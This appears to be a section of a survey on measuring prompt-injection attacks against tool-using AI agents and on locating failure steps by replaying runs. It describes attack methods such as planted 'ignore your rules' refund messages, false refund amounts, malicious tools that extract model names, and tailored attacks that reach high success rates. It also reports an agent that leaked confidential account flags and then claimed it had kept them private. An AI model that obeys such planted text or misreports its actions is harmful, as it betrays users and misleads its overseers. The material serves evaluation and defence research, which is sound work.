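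Low attack success rates aren't always due to the model being unable to carry out the attack. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) ran fixed attack wordings on AgentDojo with newer models. GPT-5.5 solved 92.7% of user tasks under attack, and the attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite solved 63.8%, and the attacks succeeded 90.0% of the time. A model that solves nine in ten user tasks could probably complete many of the attackers' tasks too, so inability is a poor explanation for GPT-5.5's low rate.

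### Net resilient performance

Some benchmarks combine usefulness and security in one score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested nine models on attacks that exploit the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Their score is

net resilient performance = utility under attack × (1 − attack success rate).

The earlier benchmark Agent Security Bench uses the same name but starts from performance without an attack. Zhang and colleagues changed this because some of their attacks add malicious tools that have no counterpart in a run without an attack.

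The two versions can give very different scores. Suppose an agent solves 90% of tasks normally and 50% under attack, and the attacker succeeds 20% of the time. The older version gives 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, which leaves out the 40-point drop in utility. The newer one gives 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. But an agent that solved half its tasks with or without an attack would also score 40% if the attacker succeeded equally often, so the newer version can't separate damage by the attacker from ordinary failure.

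Very different systems can also get the same score:

| | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Net resilient performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System X** | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| **System Y** | 50% | 20% | 40% |

X suits a job where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, but it should not make payments. In the benchmark, two real models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, got similar scores even though attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time on Qwen and 19.7% on Llama. Zhang and colleagues read the similar scores as comparable overall robustness. For the scores to match exactly, Qwen would have to complete about 1.5 times as many user tasks under attack as Llama.

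Multiplying the two rates also doesn't give the share of runs in which the agent solved the user's task and the attacker failed. For both X and Y, that share could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. Test software that checks both outcomes in every run can count these runs directly. AgentDojo's utility under attack already excludes runs with harmful side effects, so multiplying it by one minus the attack success rate would penalise some of the same runs twice.

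The score does have one advantage over the attack success rate. An agent too weak to do anything scores close to zero instead of looking perfectly safe. The MCP paper mistakenly describes a high score as a bad sign in one sentence, but higher is better according to both its formula and its discussion of the results.

### Defects in the test software

Even a well-chosen measure gives wrong results if the software that runs the test (the harness) is faulty. Shaw audited a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, which the paper does not name, and found that 39 of its 43 attacks never reached the agent. The harness planted an attack only if a free-text description of its location matched one of four built-in phrases. Otherwise it planted nothing and gave no warning, but still ran the task and counted it as an attack trial. According to Shaw, the benchmark had in effect tested a single crude attack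 dozens of times, because the agents encountered whatever default text the shared environment contained.

The harness also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, regardless of what the agent did with that tool. Many of the users' tasks needed the same tool. If a user asked for a database lookup and an attacker wanted to steal records from the database, an agent that ignored the attacker and did the lookup counted as compromised.

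Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. Checking only the name of the tool called gave 56 successful attacks (21.7%). Also checking the call's arguments, such as the recipient or the query, reduced the count to 3 (1.2%). Running the database tasks without an attack would have exposed the name-based scorer's mistake, because it would still have reported successful attacks.

Scoring by tool name is less risky when the user's task never needs the attacker's tool. One of the two tests in *Render Before Reading* counts any call to the attacker's chosen function, but users in that test only ask questions about documents.

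Another defect in the audited benchmark made defences look more harmful than they were. The harness used one small set of emails, files and data for every task, so agents often looked for files that didn't exist. It recorded the resulting failures as legitimate actions that the defence had wrongly blocked. Even the system with no defence had a high rate of these "false rejections", which should have been a warning, because it had nothing that could block an action. When Shaw rescored 282 harmless runs from the new harness to leave out such failures, the false rejection rate fell from 10.3% to 6.7%.

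Shaw's corrected results still need a baseline. Without any defence, GPT-5.6 Terra has a "false rejection" rate of 7.7%, or 4 of 52 harmless tasks. With a second model checking each tool call, the rate is 11.5%, or 6 of 52. For models that can use tools, Shaw attributes the whole rate to the defence, but by the paper's own reasoning the four failures that occurred without a defence must have another cause. The checking model therefore added about two failures, and a simpler defence had one fewer failure than no defence. The logs are more direct evidence that the checker was too strict, because they show that it blocked 6% of legitimate calls.

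The largest correction was for Llama 3.1 8B. The original benchmark reported a 62.8% attack success rate, but with Shaw's corrected harness, none of 43 attacks succeeded. The agent opened the poisoned material in 41 of those cases and completed the legitimate part of the task in 72%, so it wasn't simply failing to act.

This is a new test with different attacks, not a rescoring of the old runs. Some of the original 62.8% may have been real successes for the crude attack that the old harness repeated. Shaw attributes the earlier figure largely to the defects, but the old benchmark saved only overall percentages, so nobody can check how many successes were real. With 43 attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 8%, even for these particular attacks.

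The new harness does not start if it can't place an attack where the test specifies or if the user's task would never lead the agent to read the attack. It also gives each task its own files and saves every tool call with its arguments.

Shaw's audit covers one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common these defects are. But smaller faults occur elsewhere. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the center's staff fixed various bugs in AgentDojo's standard test cases.

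### The right tool with the wrong value

Checking a tool call's arguments matters most when the attacker wants the agent to do almost what the user asked. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, call this task tampering. In one example, an agent must settle a dispute over a damaged item. The marketplace's record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites a false policy that would raise it to $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so only the amount shows whether the attack worked.

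An agent can also get the refund amount wrong without an attack. The extra $175 in the example is a repair cost, and an agent might add one by mistake if it saw it in the file. As with other targeted attacks, the baseline is how often clean runs produce this exact outcome, a refund of $1,074.99.

The clean rate matters more when only a few outcomes are possible. In another case, a seller wants the agent to deny a refund for a camera. The buyer's and seller's test results conflict, so an agent could deny the refund without any planted text, even though the platform's policy favours the buyer. The attacks that used a single line of argument succeeded in 8 of 60 runs on this case. A reader can't tell how many of those eight denials the attacks caused without knowing how often the agents denied the refund in clean runs.

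Zhang and colleagues ran all 90 of their cases without an attack, once for each of five models, but they report only how often the agents completed the task, not how often the attacker's value appeared anyway. Agents with no defence completed 429 of the 450 clean runs. If the attacker's value had appeared in all 21 failures and in no completed runs, its rate in clean runs would be 4.7%, about 12 points below the 17.0% attack success rate. The true clean rate is probably much lower than 4.7%, but it could be higher, because the benchmark checks the user's task and the attack independently, so a run can pass both checks. Applying the attack check to the 450 clean logs would give the actual rate without new runs.

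Clean runs also help in judging defences. CaMeL, which restricts where important values such as amounts and recipients may come from, had by far the lowest attack success rate of the seven defences in the main comparison, at 1.3%. But when there was no attack, agents using CaMeL completed only 13.3% of their tasks, compared with 95.3% for agents with no defence. CaMeL looks safe here partly because its agents seldom finish their tasks. Zhang and colleagues adapted the defence and wrote its policies for their own test, so the original system might do better.

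An attack can fail without the agent recognising it. A model reviewed 442 attacked runs for each of two undefended agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 considered the planted text and rejected it in 44.3% of runs, and GLM-5 did so in 25.1%, although their attack success rates were almost the same, at 10.2% and 11.1%. In most of the other runs, the agents didn't mention the text and didn't do what the attacker wanted. In some of these runs, the agent may have judged the text correctly without writing that down, while in others it may have overlooked the text and could fall for a more prominent version.

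Attacks on an agent's choice of tool need a similar baseline. In one attack in *MCP Security Bench*, a malicious tool requests the name of the model using it, which the tool doesn't need. When no harmless alternative was available, the models supplied the name 74.0% of the time on average. In another version, the agent could choose between a harmless tool and a malicious copy described as the best in the world. The average fell to 37.6%, almost exactly half the earlier rate. Agents that ignored the description and chose between the two tools at random would produce about the same result.

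The models behind that average differed widely. With the harmless tool available, the success rate fell from 98.8% to 76.3% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 95.0% to 5.0% on GPT-4o-mini. The advertising may have had opposite effects on the two models, or each may have favoured a tool for another reason, such as its place in the list. A run with two copies and no advertising would help separate these explanations, but the main results don't include one.

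### Leaks without an attacker

Agents can give away private information even when nobody tries to steal it. In 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three unnamed models on 12 everyday office, customer-service and personal tasks with no planted attacks. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times per model (Baek, Noh and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*).

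In one task, an agent schedules a meeting with another company and sends out a summary of the previous meeting. The notes include the fact that the agent's company is considering suing the other company, which only the staff of the agent's company should know. The evaluators scored correctness and safety separately, so an agent could send a fully correct summary and still fail on safety by including the possible lawsuit.

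Between 36.5% and 100% of runs met every applicable safety requirement, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. A run could fail by leaking data to an outsider, but also by reading or keeping more data than the task needed. In one run, an agent told a customer about confidential risk flags on the customer's account, then reported that it had kept those flags private. An evaluator who relied on the agent's report would have missed the leak.

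Tool-using agents can leak data at a high rate even without an attack. In Singapore's runs of its own six tasks, model A broke at least one safety requirement 48% of the time. If an attacker's text raised that rate to 55%, a report of "55% data leakage under attack" would be accurate, but the attack would account for only 7 percentage points.

An agent can face pressure even in a test without an attacker. In a task about a delayed laptop, two of the models answered the customer's query correctly in all of Singapore's runs but didn't meet every safety requirement in any of them. The simulated customer had instructions to be pushy and to ask for the supplier's identity and prices, which the agent wasn't allowed to share. If an evaluator added an injection to this task, the clean runs would need the same pushy customer. Otherwise, the comparison would count leaks that the customer provoked as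 effects of the injection.

Baek and colleagues also avoid giving agents credit for safety when they fail too early to do harm. If an agent never sends an email, they mark the requirement to keep passwords out of the email "not applicable" and leave it out of the safety score. In Korea's runs of its own tasks, this applied to 67 of model C's 350 safety requirements. The model met 227 of the other 283, or 80.2%. Counting the untested requirements as passes would have raised its score to 84.0%.

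The two institutes got different results from the same tasks and models. On the Singapore tasks, Model B was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but only 35.0% of Korea's. That 23-point gap arose without any attack. An evaluator who took the clean rate from one institute and the attacked rate from the other could wrongly conclude that an ineffective attack had a large effect.

Some failures came from the simulated user, which was also a language model. In a flight-booking task, it confirmed a reservation that didn't exist and supplied made-up details, which the agent then used in later steps. Such errors can occur in both clean and attacked runs, so evaluators should check for them before blaming the agent or an attacker.

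### Attacks that are too weak

Most of the errors covered so far in this section make attacks look more harmful than they are, but testing with weak attacks makes them look less harmful. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks better than most models. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

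The comparison avoids the selection problem described earlier, because the team developed its attacks on some user tasks and measured their success on others. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which the team hadn't used to develop them. The model is two years old, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents, but the gap shows how far a standard set of attacks can understate the risk.

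Subtracting a clean rate can't correct this kind of error. If the attacker's goal never occurs in clean runs, the excess is 11 points for the old attack and 81 for the new one. Both figures correctly measure how much harm a particular attack added, but neither is an upper limit on what a better attacker could do.

As with jailbreaks, testing an attack only once can understate the risk. CAISI found that the average success rate across five attacker goals rose from 57% to 80% when it tried each attack 25 times. The goals ranged in severity from sending a harmless email to copying and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom.

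More recent models show a similar gap between fixed and tailored attacks. In *Render Before Reading*, attacks with fixed wording succeeded 1.5% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 in AgentDojo. The researchers then used two automated methods and 144 hours of human expert work to find stronger attacks. On a set of banking tasks, at least one of these attacks worked in 97.6% of cases.

The 1.5% and 97.6% figures aren't directly comparable. The 97.6% covers only banking tasks and counts a case as a success if any of many attacks works, so it reflects extra tries as well as better attacks. Reporting the best single attack on the same tasks would show how much of the increase came from better wording. Even so, the 97.6% is a strong reason not to treat the 1.5% as evidence of security. It also means GPT-5.5's 0.8% shows resistance to those fixed wordings, but not necessarily to an attacker who studies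 the model.

A set of attacks can also be too narrow. Most benchmarks plant instructions, but *Beyond Instruction Override* also includes false statements of fact, such as a claim that the authorised refund is $1,074.99. A defence that detects and removes suspicious text cut the success rate from 15.0% to 2.4% for attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue, but only from 18.6% to 12.1% for false claims about the current situation. A benchmark limited to planted instructions would have made the defence look more effective than it was, because false claims still succeeded about five times as often.

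Shaw's result for Llama 3.1 8B has the same limitation. The 43 attacks were fixed in advance, and many required the agent to follow a subtle chain of steps. As Shaw acknowledges, a cruder instruction or one tailored to the model might still work. The corrected harness removed the evidence that this agent was highly vulnerable, but it didn't show that the agent was safe.

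## Tracing a failure to one step by replay

Comparing attacked and clean runs shows how much an attack raises an agent's failure rate. But an investigator often has one failed run of 50 or 100 steps and wants to know which step caused the failure. Investigators usually read the transcript (the record of what the agent saw and did) and mark the first serious mistake.

### What a transcript can show

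*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for testing how well models can trace a failure to one step. It defines the decisive error as the earliest step at which correcting a mistake would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts looked for this step by reading the logs of 184 failures, without rerunning the agents. They recorded the agent responsible, the step, the reason and whether they had any doubt. The work took about 84 hours, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. The best automated method at the time identified the labelled step in 14.2% of cases.

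Labeling a step this way means guessing what the agent would have done otherwise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that such a label can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite a study of multi-agent systems in which poor checking of results, one of the study's failure categories, was also common in successful runs.

Percentages calculated from many transcripts have the same weakness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents, to see which channel carried the successful ones. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the 9,199 successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the 266 test tasks the researchers could classify. The 84.9% therefore mostly reflects how the benchmark's designers distributed the attacks, and is not a good reason to guard service responses first. By the published counts, attacks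 succeeded in 57.9% of runs through services and 56.5% of runs through local files, memory and tool descriptions.

After adjustment for the type of attack and the harmful behaviour, the odds ratio between the channels was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data can't show which channel is more dangerous. The two groups of tasks also differed without an attacker, since agents failed 13.5% of the clean versions in the service group and 8.8% in the other.

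Labels can also follow a convention. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on label-based tests. They also checked 596 failed customer-service runs for an action that made the goal unreachable and found one in only 66 (11%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, and the label marked the point where it gave up. On the failures with a confirmed decisive action, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

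### How replay works

Replay tests the guess with an experiment:

1. Restore the files, accounts and agent history to their state just before the step in question.
2. Change one thing, such as the agent's action or a text it reads.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, and repeat this several times.
4. Continue equally often from the same state without the change, and compare the success rates.

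The same agent has to continue, because a stronger one might recover from a mistake that ruins the run for the original. The repeats and the comparison are necessary because agents often succeed or fail by chance. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu et al., 2026) reran 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. It also restarted 536 failed runs from the beginning, without any guidance, and 6.9% succeeded within three attempts. A debugging tool that only restarted the task would get credit for those successes.

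Some of them weren't real repairs. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents never obtained the weather records, but in one rerun they answered 30% and acknowledged that the figure came from general historical patterns. The checker accepted this answer.

Restoring the recorded steps reproduces the original failure more often than starting again does. In Luan and colleagues' tests, the same failure recurred in 80.8% of restored runs and 68.0% of full reruns. The difference was larger when the restored part was longer.

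### Checking transcript labels by replay

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used replay to test the labels that models assign when they read transcripts. They restored 47 failed runs of a coding agent at many steps and let the agent continue at least eight times from each step to estimate its chance of success from there. In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started before a routine file search and in none of 32 started after it, because the search had led it to the wrong part of the code.

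Four OpenAI models then read the transcripts and marked the first mistake. The measured chance of success didn't fall at 66% of the steps they marked. The models identified the step with the largest fall in only 7 of their 188 answers. The two newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also each marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. Most marked steps had only about 16 continuations on each side, so replay could easily miss a real fall of a few points. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, with no single step accounting for half of the loss, so there may be no decisive step for an investigator to find. In simulations, even the full replay procedure identified the step with the largest fall only 28% of the time.

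### Redrawing a step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call causes the harm, but it only carries out a decision the agent has already made.

At any step of a recorded run, Shah's software can make the model decide again, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. The main test keeps all the earlier steps, has the same model decide again at the chosen step, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times.

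Redrawing an early decision also redraws every later one, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose a run has three steps, only the second matters, and the agent gets it wrong half the time. Redrawing step 1 or step 2 rescues half of the runs, and redrawing step 3 rescues none. Shah therefore chooses the last step where redrawing still makes a clear difference, which here is step 2.

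This rule can miss an attack that works every time. If the planted message makes the agent choose the refund in every continuation, redrawing the decision changes nothing, so no step stands out. The investigator then has to replace the message itself.

Some failures happen only if two steps both go wrong. Testing one step at a time gives each of them full credit for the failure, so Shah divides the credit using the Shapley value, the rule described earlier for pipelines. In a simulated run of this kind, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45 of a total of about 0.91, and an irrelevant third step received almost nothing. Shah validated the method only on simulations with known answers, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

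### Correcting a step

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) corrects the steps of a failed run instead of redrawing them. A language model proposes three small corrections for each step, and the software works out what would follow from each correction. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and the method keeps the smallest correction that works.

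This repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). However, 354 of those repairs come from three of the four benchmarks, where the method predicted the outcome of the corrected run instead of executing it.

The responsibility score is yes or no, so it doesn't divide credit between steps. Two steps both score 1 if correcting either one would rescue the run, and both score 0 if the run needs both corrections at once. The score also doesn't control for lucky recoveries. If an agent restarted at a certain step would succeed 20% of the time anyway, at least one of three useless corrections would appear to work 49% of the time.

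### ReplayRCA and its placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add that control. Their benchmark uses a simulated online shop in which agents issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and correct stock records. A program checks whether the final state is exactly right. When an agent fails, a second model reads the whole run and chooses one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The score is

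causal repair = success rate after the replacement action − success rate after the original action.

The second term removes successes that come from restarting the agent rather than from the diagnosis. The diagnosing model also can't simply tell the agent what to do, because the software deletes or shortens any free text in the replacement action.

Canale and Soulis wanted failures that rarely recover on their own, so they kept a run only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three attempts and then succeeded in at most one of five continuations with its original action. In this calibration check, the 62 remaining failures recovered in 3.5% of continuations. The true rate is probably a little higher, because the researchers used the same continuations to select the runs.

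Recovery was much more common from other points in the same runs. When the researchers replayed the original action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Subtracting the placebo gave a score of −0.6 points, about what we should expect from a change that does nothing. Without that subtraction, the 27.7% success rate would look like a moderately good diagnosis.

Grok 4.7 had the best score of the 13 models tested, at +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Its replacements succeeded 55.8% of the time, and the placebo removed only 4.5 points from that. DeepSeek V4 Pro's replacements succeeded almost as often (53.2%), but the placebo removed 10.9 points because the agent was more likely to recover by itself from the steps DeepSeek chose.

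These scores don't reliably rank the models. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, not even the 19-point gap between Grok and the lowest scorer, Claude Haiku 5.5. With a higher reasoning setting, Haiku's score rose from +32.3 to +47.4, which would have moved it from last place to fourth. The 62 failures also came from small models in one simulated company, and one model produced 41 of them.

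The last-step rule does much worse here than it did against labels. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose the step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last one.

### Why a successful repair may not find the cause

In one of the 62 failures, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and send an email about it. The run failed after 44 steps because the email was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed several different repairs.

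| Replacement | Success after replacement | Success after original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a rewritten email (nine models) | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 or +80 |
| Step 34: look up one order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a different order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: change the amount of a refund (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

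The original action did better at step 42 than at step 43, probably because the agent can rewrite the email when restarted at step 42 but sends the same faulty one again when restarted at step 43.

Two of the successful repairs are nine steps apart, so they can't both be where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give a simpler example, in which an agent skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund would repair the run, and the benchmark accepts either.

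Correcting the agent's action is reasonable for an operator who wants the task done, but it doesn't separate an attack from an ordinary failure. Correcting the refund at step 40 works whether the agent misread a genuine policy or an attacker planted a false one. To test for the attack, the investigator has to change the attacker's text and let the agent choose its own actions.

### Checking the restored state

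Replay depends on restoring the saved state accurately, and copies restored from the same snapshot can agree with one another and still be wrong. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a test environment in 24 states. A fixed script took the place of the model, and tool calls failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. Five copies restored from each snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they diverged from the live run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 states at the 20% rate.

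The snapshots did not include the environment's position in the random number stream that decided which calls failed, so every copy restarted from the same wrong position. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 states matched the live run.

The final grade never changed, because the script kept retrying failed calls until they worked. Comparing grades alone would have missed the problem. A real model might change its plan after a failed call, which could change the grade.

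Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that claims about why an agent failed should come with a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separate reference run. How closely the runs must agree depends on the claim. Explaining an exact sequence of events requires a restored run that reproduces it step by step. Comparing success rates requires only that restored and live runs succeed about equally often. A different random sequence is then less of a problem, provided the continuations don't all share it.

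Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show how much the number of matching replays depends on what the evaluator compares. They replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. With the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 replays matched the recording in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of that gap came from differences in messages about expired logins. When they ignored printed output, 66 matched without the reset and 70 with it.

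Restored runs can pass all these checks and still differ in a way that matters later. Liu and Lu restored one run in two ways that both passed. In one version, the agent's current login token happened to match an earlier one, and in the other it didn't. Logging out cancelled the current token, so a later attempt to change a playlist with the earlier token failed in the first version and worked in the second.

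### A proposed test for a suspected attack

The design below is a proposal, and its figures are invented. Suppose an agent summarises a supplier's contract and pays the bill late, and an investigator then finds planted text in the contract. The investigator restarts the agent from its state just before it read the contract, with the planted text either left in place, replaced by inert text of the same length, or removed. The investigator tests each version both with the summariser and with the whole contract passed to the payment stage, and runs each of the six conditions 50 times.

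| Share of continuations that pay late | Planted text | Inert text | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summariser in use** | 70% | 35% | 30% |
| **Whole contract passed on** | 10% | 5% | 5% |

With the summariser, the attacker's wording adds 35 points and the extra length adds 5. Without the summariser, the wording adds only 5 points, so most of the attack's damage depends on the summariser. With 50 continuations per condition, the 95% interval around the 35-point effect runs from about 17 to 53 points. The 5-point effects could easily be due to chance.

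The planted-text condition also serves as the placebo, since it repeats what happened in the incident. The investigator chose this run because it failed, so the recorded failure shouldn't count towards the 70%. If the new continuations with the planted text almost never paid late, either the incident was unusual or the restored state is incomplete.

Even accurate failure rates wouldn't establish what caused this particular late payment. If the failure rate is 70% with the planted text and 30% without it, the limits given earlier imply that between 57% and 100% of the failures with the text would not have happened without it.

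The investigator has to freeze the state before the agent first reads the planted text. Suppose a different planted text made an agent change a supplier's saved bank details at step 10, and the agent paid the wrong account at step 40. Deleting the text from the agent's history at step 39 would leave the false bank details in place, so the agent would still pay the wrong account and the attack would look harmless. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, editing the history while holding the rest of the state fixed measures only the direct effect of what the agent is shown.

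*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that already uses a smaller version of this test while an agent is working. It restores the state at the point where a tool returns its result, then reruns the agent's next decision with the original text and with a cleaned version to see whether the agent still proposes the same action. It does not carry out any of the replayed actions. The proposed design also follows each continuation to its outcome, and it adds the inert text and the bypassed summariser. The studies of context compaction described earlier continued agents from restored states in a similar way.

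### Practical limits

Models hosted by another company may not allow exact replay. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one hosted model with the same random seed, none of four comparable calls gave the same answer, whereas all 34 did on a server they controlled. An investigator using a hosted model therefore has to compare rates over many continuations. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model since the incident, in which case the same agent can no longer continue the run.

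Replay requires many continuations. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 per failed run, and the proposed test would use 300 for one incident. They could also restore only 74% of the runs they tried, mostly because the rest printed values that changed from one run to the next. They dropped the runs they couldn't restore, so their results may not apply to agents in less predictable environments.

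The outside world is harder to restore than a simulated shop. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run. Payments and emails are even harder to replay, because the first run already sent them and an investigator can't send them another 300 times. Shah excludes real tools with lasting effects and uses mock ones. An investigator would need a mock bank and a mock mail server that respond as the real ones did on the day of the incident, and any difference from the real ones could change what the agent does next.
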